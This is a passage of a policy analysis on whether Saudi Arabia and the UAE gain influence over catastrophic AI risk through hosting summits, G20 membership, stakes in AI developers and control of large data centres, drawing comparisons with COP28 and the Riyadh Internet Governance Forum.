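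Riyadh's 2027 calendar is now crowded. The GAIN Summit and the FII are about a month apart, the UN World Data Forum does not yet have a date, and the World Economic Forum may also return. Some of the same ministers and chief executives will get several invitations to Saudi Arabia that year, and most of the executives are unlikely to choose a summit on AI governance.

### Who stays away?

For meetings on frontier AI, the war's effect on who attends matters more than its effect on total attendance. Skift reported in April that regional visitors were still travelling to Gulf events while Western delegates were pulling back. A religious tourism forum in Madinah attracted 40,000 people during the war. A frontier AI meeting can't rely on regional visitors in the same way, because the leading developers and the AI safety institutes are all based elsewhere. If those organisations or their insurers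 advise staff against the trip, the meeting may still be well attended, but without the people who could change how models are tested.

The regional war is a serious risk for the 2028 summit. The UAE's turn to host is an informal arrangement, so the other hosts could move the meeting fairly easily, perhaps to Japan, if the Gulf were unsafe. They might prefer a smaller change, such as sending ministers to Abu Dhabi and holding the technical sessions elsewhere or online.

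The working groups would be easier to protect than the summit. They can prepare most of a text by video call, as the Swiss plan to do, and a government can write to companies about their Seoul commitments from anywhere. If the UAE did this work in 2027, it would have something to hand over even if the summit moved, whereas it would have very little if it had put its effort into the venue.

### More governance, or more conferences?

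The rivalry could in principle encourage work on AI safety. If one state set up an AI safety institute, the other might want one too, and G42's safety framework already gives Humain something to match. Such competition would be welcome even if the motive was vanity. But so far there is no sign that either state is hurrying to do any of this because of the other.

Competition for prestige tends to reward what newspapers can compare, mostly the numbers of speakers, countries and deals. The commercial events already overlap considerably. AI Everything Abu Dhabi advertised more than 400 companies and organisations from 60 countries, including about 150 start-ups, and much of its programme would fit into the GAIN Summit. Holding two trade fairs does little harm, but it takes up the time of officials who might otherwise prepare something more demanding.

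The two countries duplicate each other much less in governance. The UAE has no equivalent of the Riyadh Charter or ICAIRE, and Saudi Arabia has no turn hosting the summit series. Rivalry does not explain much of this work either, since the ideas for the Charter, the ethics forum and the summit series all came from outside the Gulf. On present evidence, the rivalry has probably led to some additional conferences but very little additional governance work.

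The rivalry may also hinder joint research, a less visible harm. If the two countries ever tested models' safeguards in Arabic, one shared set of tests would be cheaper and probably better than two. To build it, research groups in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi would need to visit each other regularly. If the visa problems that companies reported in February 2026 also affect researchers, even a small project like that would be difficult.

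## Does hosting give either state influence over catastrophic AI risk?

Hosting has so far brought Saudi Arabia and the UAE plenty of attention but very little influence over catastrophic AI risk. It could bring more, since the UAE hosted the 2023 UN climate summit and presided over a text that called for a move away from fossil fuels, its own main export. But AI developers and the American and Chinese governments make the most important decisions about catastrophic risk, and they can do so without a summit. The two states' money and data centres may give them more influence than hosting does, although neither state is known to have used these to ask for safer models.

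### Hosting as image-building

The American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for a country's ability to get what it wants by attracting others instead of threatening or paying them. Countries often seek it by hosting events. For the few days of an AI event, foreign reporters write about the host country in connection with AI rather than oil or political prisoners.

The attention a host attracts can also damage its reputation. Paul Brannagan and Richard Giulianotti, who studied Qatar's preparations for the 2022 football World Cup, called this "soft disempowerment". Much of the attention on Qatar went to the treatment of migrant workers.

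When Fox News asked Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in 2023 about "sportswashing" (using sport to improve a country's image), he replied that he would continue if it added 1% to Saudi Arabia's GDP. By that standard, an AI summit that brings in contracts is a success regardless of its effect on safety.

The UAE also ran a campaign to improve its image before COP28, the 2023 climate summit, and involved some of the world's biggest public relations firms, according to the Chartered Governance Institute, a British professional body. Journalists found edits to Wikipedia pages about the summit's president and fake social media accounts that promoted the UAE's climate record.

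A good reputation can give a host influence, but only over some decisions. Governments may let a respected host run a working group or write the first draft of a text, but a company is very unlikely to delay a model because its executives think well of Saudi Arabia as a host.

### The Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy, met in Riyadh in December 2024. Objections began more than a year earlier. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners argued that campaigners could not safely attend, and that this would exclude "the very voices that give legitimacy to the Forum", according to Scoop's *IGF In Saudi Arabia*. In September 2024, 40 organisations called on the kingdom to free people jailed for online speech. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International,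 urged the Saudi authorities to make real reforms rather than use the forum for "image-washing", Amnesty International UK reported. Days before the opening, the kingdom had not met the 40 organisations' demand, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2024).

In one of the cases, the Saudi authorities arrested two volunteer Wikipedia administrators, Osama Khalid and Ziad al-Sufyani, in 2020. Khalid's five-year sentence rose to 32 years when he appealed, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement* (2024). The organisation took part in the forum online but refused to go to Riyadh. In 2026 it helped run a preparatory workshop for the Geneva AI summit, so some of those who stay away from Saudi Arabia help to shape AI meetings elsewhere.

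ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024), from a Saudi human rights group, describes what happened at the forum:

- Lina Alhathloul of ALQST spoke by video link because she considered it too dangerous to attend. Human Rights Watch put her name card in front of an empty chair.
- Her session covered spyware and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Afterwards its recording disappeared from YouTube and its transcript from the forum's website, though both later returned. The forum's UN secretariat confirmed that it had come under pressure to remove them.
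- Someone broke into an Access Now session and showed pornography just after a speaker had mentioned Khashoggi's murder.
- Amnesty lost its flyers about two women in prison for online speech, because somebody confiscated them from its stand.

ALQST suspects the Saudi authorities were behind all of these incidents. The evidence is weaker for the hacking and the pressure on the secretariat, because nobody has identified the hackers and ALQST does not report who applied the pressure. But a host is responsible for security at its own meeting, and the confiscation of the flyers is hard to explain as an accident.

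The Saudi government rejects much of the criticism. It told UN experts that Manahel al-Otaibi, one of the women on Amnesty's flyers, had committed terrorist offences. In his Fox News interview, the crown prince did say he was ashamed of a death sentence that a court had given a retired teacher for online posts, and blamed laws that he said he was changing. (The teacher later received 30 years instead.)

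The UAE has a similar problem. It opened a mass trial of more than 80 people in December 2023, while COP28 was under way in Dubai. The government accused them of running a secret terrorist organisation, but human rights groups described many of them as peaceful critics. Supporters of the Emirati system emphasise its competence instead. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues that the city shows how advanced technology and reliable government can strengthen each other.

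These objections concern catastrophic risk as well as human rights. Governments often learn about dangerous models from company employees, outside testers and journalists, who will say less in a country where an awkward recording can disappear from the official website. Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have citywide surveillance camera networks, and a tester who knows an unreleased model's weaknesses may not want to take a laptop there.

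But the damage would probably be uneven. British and American government scientists can hold a closed session on biological weapons in Abu Dhabi at little personal risk, but an Emirati dissident or a Saudi critic of AI surveillance cannot join them. The UAE could reduce the problem in 2028 by promising entry to accredited critics and letting an outside body keep the recordings.

Boycotts are unlikely to stop wealthy states with poor human rights records from hosting meetings like the Internet Governance Forum. As the Global Network Initiative points out, the UN gives the forum little money, which limits the number of countries that can afford to host. These states will go on hosting unless somebody else offers to pay.

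### The case for a Gulf host

AI rules written only by Western democracies would not bind China, and would leave out most of the countries where people will use the technology. A contributor to The Conversation made a version of this argument about climate change, accepting that fear of oil companies' influence was legitimate but arguing that calls to boycott COP28 and ban the region's choice of leader were undermining the credibility of UN negotiations. A blog post from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, described the UAE's role as absurd, but no more absurd than Britain hosting COP26. Earlier hosts of AI summits also had commercial interests.

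The Gulf states can also reach governments that avoid Western meetings. In August 2023 Saudi Arabia got China to attend talks in Jeddah on the war in Ukraine, after China had stayed away from an earlier round in Copenhagen. This was a success for Saudi diplomacy, though the talks did not end the war or produce a joint text.

It is less clear that either state could act as an intermediary between Washington and Beijing on AI. Both have bought technology from Chinese companies such as Huawei, but Al Olama said in 2024 that the UAE and the United States would be completely aligned on AI. Winter-Levy reported that some American policymakers hoped to use access to computing power to draw the Gulf states away from China. A government in that position can probably get both powers to attend a meeting, but neither power has much reason to trust it with a secret or let it settle a dispute.

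Small and middle-sized states have still influenced international rules, and three older cases suggest when they can:

| Subject | What the smaller state did | What the great powers did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Ireland proposed a ban on their spread in 1958 | The US and the Soviet Union wrote most of the 1968 treaty |
| Landmines | Canada convened the talks that led to a ban in 1997 | The US, Russia and China stayed out |
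| Bank safety | Switzerland provided the venue, Basel | The US and Britain pushed through much of the first agreement on capital rules |

The Irish case is the most encouraging for the Gulf. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and little power, but it kept the spread of nuclear weapons on the UN agenda until the two superpowers decided that a treaty suited them. The landmine treaty was useful without the great powers because many other armies gave up their mines, but an agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

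The political scientist Jonas Tallberg explained in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) why chairing a negotiation can matter even for a weak state. The chair controls the procedure and hears privately what each government could accept. It can use this knowledge to find a deal the others would have missed and to choose the version it likes best. The UAE had both opportunities as president of COP28.

### What the UAE changed at COP28

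Sultan Al Jaber, the president of COP28, also ran the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC. Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues (2023) followed the talks draft by draft in *COP28*, written for the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief.

Al Jaber had an early success with a fund for countries that suffer climate disasters. Rich countries had resisted the idea for decades, and negotiators had settled the details only a few weeks before the summit. The Emirati team published a proposed text the night before the opening. About two hours into the first session, Al Jaber asked for objections, heard none, and declared the text adopted. He then promised $100 million from the UAE, and Germany promised the same, which brought the fund to the $200 million minimum that the World Bank needed to set it up. No COP had agreed anything so substantial on its first day. The host deserves much of the credit,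 although the fund's contents came mostly from earlier negotiations and the money raised by the end of the summit covered less than 0.2% of developing countries' annual needs.

Reaching a deal on fossil fuels was harder. The summit had to agree on a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and at least 127 countries wanted it to call for phasing out fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia was a prominent opponent, and all decisions needed consensus. The head of OPEC, the oil producers' group, wrote to its members urging them to reject any wording that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions.

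| Draft | What it offered on fossil fuels |
|---|---|
| First | A list of ideas, including phasing them "down/out" |
| 5 December | Two versions of a phase-out, or no text |
| 8 December | Four versions of a phase-out, or no text |
| 11 December, from the UAE presidency | No phase-out, only actions that countries "could" take |
| 13 December, final | A call on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels" |

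The UAE presidency's draft was weaker than the earlier options. The American envoy, the European Union, Britain and many poor and island countries condemned it, and an Irish minister negotiating for the EU threatened to walk out. Majid Al Suwaidi, the summit's director-general, said afterwards that the presidency had expected this reaction and wanted the draft to start conversations. That may be true, but a host would have reason to say so even if it had simply written a bad draft. Twelve hours of shuttle diplomacy produced the final version.

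The UAE probably contributed to the result, but the final text improved on the UAE's own draft because other governments revolted against it. The previous summit, in Egypt, had not agreed to mention all fossil fuels, and Al Jaber openly invited countries to include them. An oil producer may also have been better placed than a country like Denmark to persuade Saudi Arabia. Haldar (2024) gave much of the credit to a *majlis*, a traditional Emirati discussion that Al Jaber held when the talks had stalled. A veteran observer told Carbon Brief that the *majlis* was pointless because countries only repeated their positions. The review was also due that year whoever hosted, and the coalition for a phase-out was already large.

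The final text also reflected the host's interests. It did not call for a phase-out of fossil fuels, set no near-term target and recognised a role for "transitional fuels", a phrase that Russia had pushed for and most readers took to mean gas. The wording about both producing and consuming fossil fuels disappeared between the last two drafts, though nobody has shown that the UAE removed it.

The UAE's conflict of interest damaged its credibility. Three days before the summit opened, Rowlatt's *COP28* (2023) revealed leaked briefing papers for the UAE team's meetings with at least 27 governments, including plans to discuss fossil fuel deals with 15 of them. The team told the BBC that "private meetings are private", and Al Jaber later called the allegations false. A member of the summit's advisory board resigned. During the talks, Al Jaber had to explain a video in which he had said that no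 science showed a fossil fuel phase-out would limit warming to 1.5°C. This scrutiny may have made him more determined to produce a text on fossil fuels, since failure would have confirmed what his critics were saying.

The Dubai wording has lasted, but mainly as a point of dispute. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian hosts proposed a "pact" without a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU for insisting on the Dubai phrase when many developing countries were ready to accept the pact. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead blamed a small group that had blocked any such language. Either way, three years after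 Dubai, governments still cared enough about the phrase to let a summit fail over it, and its hosts could not get them to agree.

A summit on AI would lack much of what made the Dubai text possible. Climate negotiators had a treaty and a deadline. Most importantly, more than a hundred governments were already demanding a phase-out of fossil fuels and were prepared to oppose the host when it offered too little. No bloc of that size is asking for limits on frontier models, so if the UAE produced a weak draft on AI in 2028, ministers might sign it without objecting.

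The UAE could face a similar conflict of interest, because its officials might use meetings about AI rules to sell data centre capacity. The lesson from Dubai is to give the negotiations and the deals to separate teams early.

### Who decides about catastrophic risk?

In late November 2026, for example, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had become worried that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Over a few days he talked to the British government's AI Security Institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These were the people he thought could tell him how dangerous the models were and what their developers would do next.

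Developers decide what to train, which tests to run and when to release a model. The American and Chinese governments can overrule them, and sometimes do. Shortly before Burnham took office, the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. It made that decision outside any summit, and the countries that relied on the model had no vote. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States.

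Government testers have a different kind of influence because their findings can change what the other two groups believe. The British institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government with its own testers can check such a warning, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend on what other governments and the companies choose to tell them.

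A host can try to influence each of these groups, for instance by asking developers to report on their past promises, but it needs to offer more than a venue. Britain, for example, has a laboratory staffed by specialists, and its latest budget included another £500 million for frontier testing and cyber defence.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Saudi Arabia's seat at the G20, which the UAE lacks, may soon matter more than any of the events in Riyadh or Dubai.

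The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, showed what a powerful host can do. In September, G20 ministers met in North Carolina and agreed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The principles aim to use existing regulators where possible, write new rules only for problems that current laws can't handle, and consider what a country loses by adopting a technology late. All members, including Saudi Arabia, backed the text. The ministers' longer statement (G20, 2026) contains nothing on dangerous capabilities or loss of control, but it affirms that consumers will determine through competition which AI models best meet their needs.

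The companies attended in large numbers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the meeting that governments should not regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Governments have to deal with catastrophic AI risks while they are still hypothetical. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, raised the dangers of rogue AI models, but the EU still joined the consensus.

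The United States would have had great influence over the text whichever city hosted, so the result cannot simply be put down to hosting. The G20's approach to AI also changes less between presidencies than the celebrations suggested. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, examined nine years of the group's documents and found a fairly steady, sector-by-sector approach whichever country held the presidency. The Carolina Principles probably moved that approach further towards light regulation without replacing it.

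G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption in December at President Trump's golf club in Florida, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The online encyclopedia entry *2026 G20 Miami summit* lists the UAE among the invited guests. The UAE received its fourth invitation in a row for 2025, from South Africa, and took part in that year's G20 working group on AI, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *United Arab Emirates Participates in Second G20 Sherpa Meeting*. A guest can speak and lobby but cannot withhold consensus as a member can, and it needs a new invitation from each host.

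Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham has proposed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

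The first three go much further on catastrophic risk than the Carolina Principles, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards to go with them. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain presents itself as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), which is roughly the role a Gulf host would like to play.

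The United States is an obvious obstacle to the compact. At the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted, Narendra Modi asked for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. According to Deccan Herald, the United States had already rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Britain may have to choose between a text that the United States will sign and one that requires independent checks.

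This gives Saudi Arabia a real chance to influence a text on frontier safety without hosting anything. It could support the guardrail on independent checks, which fits what it signed in Seoul, or ask for a deadline for incident reporting. It could also help weaken both. Its government has not publicly taken a prominent position on the compact, which Burnham set out only on 30 November. The UAE would have to work through Britain, and might be able to offer its own 2028 summit as the place for governments to review what has happened to the compact.

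### Money in AI companies

The two states also own parts of the companies that build frontier models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, joined Anthropic's $65 billion fundraising round in 2026 and owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Humain put $3 billion into a $20 billion round at xAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI then merged with SpaceX and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

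Sheikh Tahnoon can probably get a meeting with the head of any of these companies. In principle, he could ask each of them the same questions about dangerous capabilities and make the answers a condition of MGX's next investment. Such meetings may be more useful than a summit panel because they are private and involve the person who can delay a release.

It is doubtful that the money buys any control. According to EnterpriseAM, it is unclear whether MGX has board seats that would let it see the companies' plans. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but it provided only 15% of one funding round, and its shares are now in a much larger company that also builds rockets. An investor's bargaining power is usually greatest before it pays, and once these companies sell shares to the public, they will depend less on any single fund.

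In a 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, obtained by WIRED, Amodei worried that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. He wanted to take their money without accepting other conditions. He was worried about investors with bad intentions, but a company that resists their pressure will also find it easier to resist an investor that asks for more safety tests.

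MGX does not seem to be an investor that would press developers on safety. According to Semafor, it aims to do about $10 billion of deals a year and backs three rivals because it sees different markets for them, with OpenAI strong among consumers and Anthropic among businesses. As a shareholder, it wants growth, and a delayed model would cost it money. There is no public sign that MGX or Humain has asked a developer to run a test, publish a safety policy or hold back a model.

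These stakes could also embarrass the UAE as a summit host. In 2028 its government may have to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI whether they kept their promises, while a state-backed fund profits from their success. The government should at least disclose the stakes before it asks.

### What could a host of chips demand?

The UAE and American companies are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which they describe as the largest AI site outside the United States. Saudi Arabia has bought advanced American chips for Humain and plans large sites of its own. If developers come to rely on these sites to train frontier models, the host governments will have something the developers need.

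A developer can write a model's code anywhere, but a large training run needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months. It is hard to hide from whoever owns the building. A government that wanted to use this could proceed roughly as follows:

1. It makes safety conditions part of the licence for every large data centre, so that they apply before a customer arrives.
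2. The operator has to identify its customers and report any training run above a set amount of computing.
3. The developer has to show that independent experts will test the model for dangerous capabilities, and say what result would make it stop.
4. Inspectors check that the run matches the report.
5. If it does not, the operator suspends the customer's access to the chips.

The fourth step is technically the hardest. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer keeps records of the whole run. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips match the records. The method would require changes to the chips' built-in software and a reliable list of where the chips are, so no government could introduce it immediately.

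Developers could also avoid the conditions by training their models elsewhere. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and a developer that disliked Emirati rules could train its model in Texas and use data centres in Abu Dhabi only to answer customers' questions. The UAE could also demand test results for models that only run there, but by then the developer would already have built the model. If Saudi Arabia and the UAE set the same conditions, developers could not pressure one to loosen its rules by threatening to move to the other, though they could still go to other countries.

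American export rules are a more basic limit. Neither state makes the most advanced chips, and American companies need their government's permission to sell them to the Gulf. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The US government's main worry is that China will get the chips or access to them. The US government can refuse the next shipment if a host government does something it dislikes.

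An Emirati demand to inspect a model's weights would probably fail, because American officials and developers both want to keep foreign governments away from the weights of leading models. They might see some inspections as espionage, and they might sometimes be right.

A more modest condition could work. The UAE could require proof that American or British government testers had examined a model before anyone ran it on a large Emirati site. Emirati officials would not need to see the weights, and the US government would have less reason to object. If the United States made safety testing a condition of its export licences, the Gulf states could help enforce it, but the influence would then be mostly American.

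Neither state is known to have asked for anything like this. The UAE came closest when it proposed a chip-tracking platform to the Pax Silica group. The platform would provide one part of Shavit's method, but no reported version of the proposal checks what the chips are used to train.
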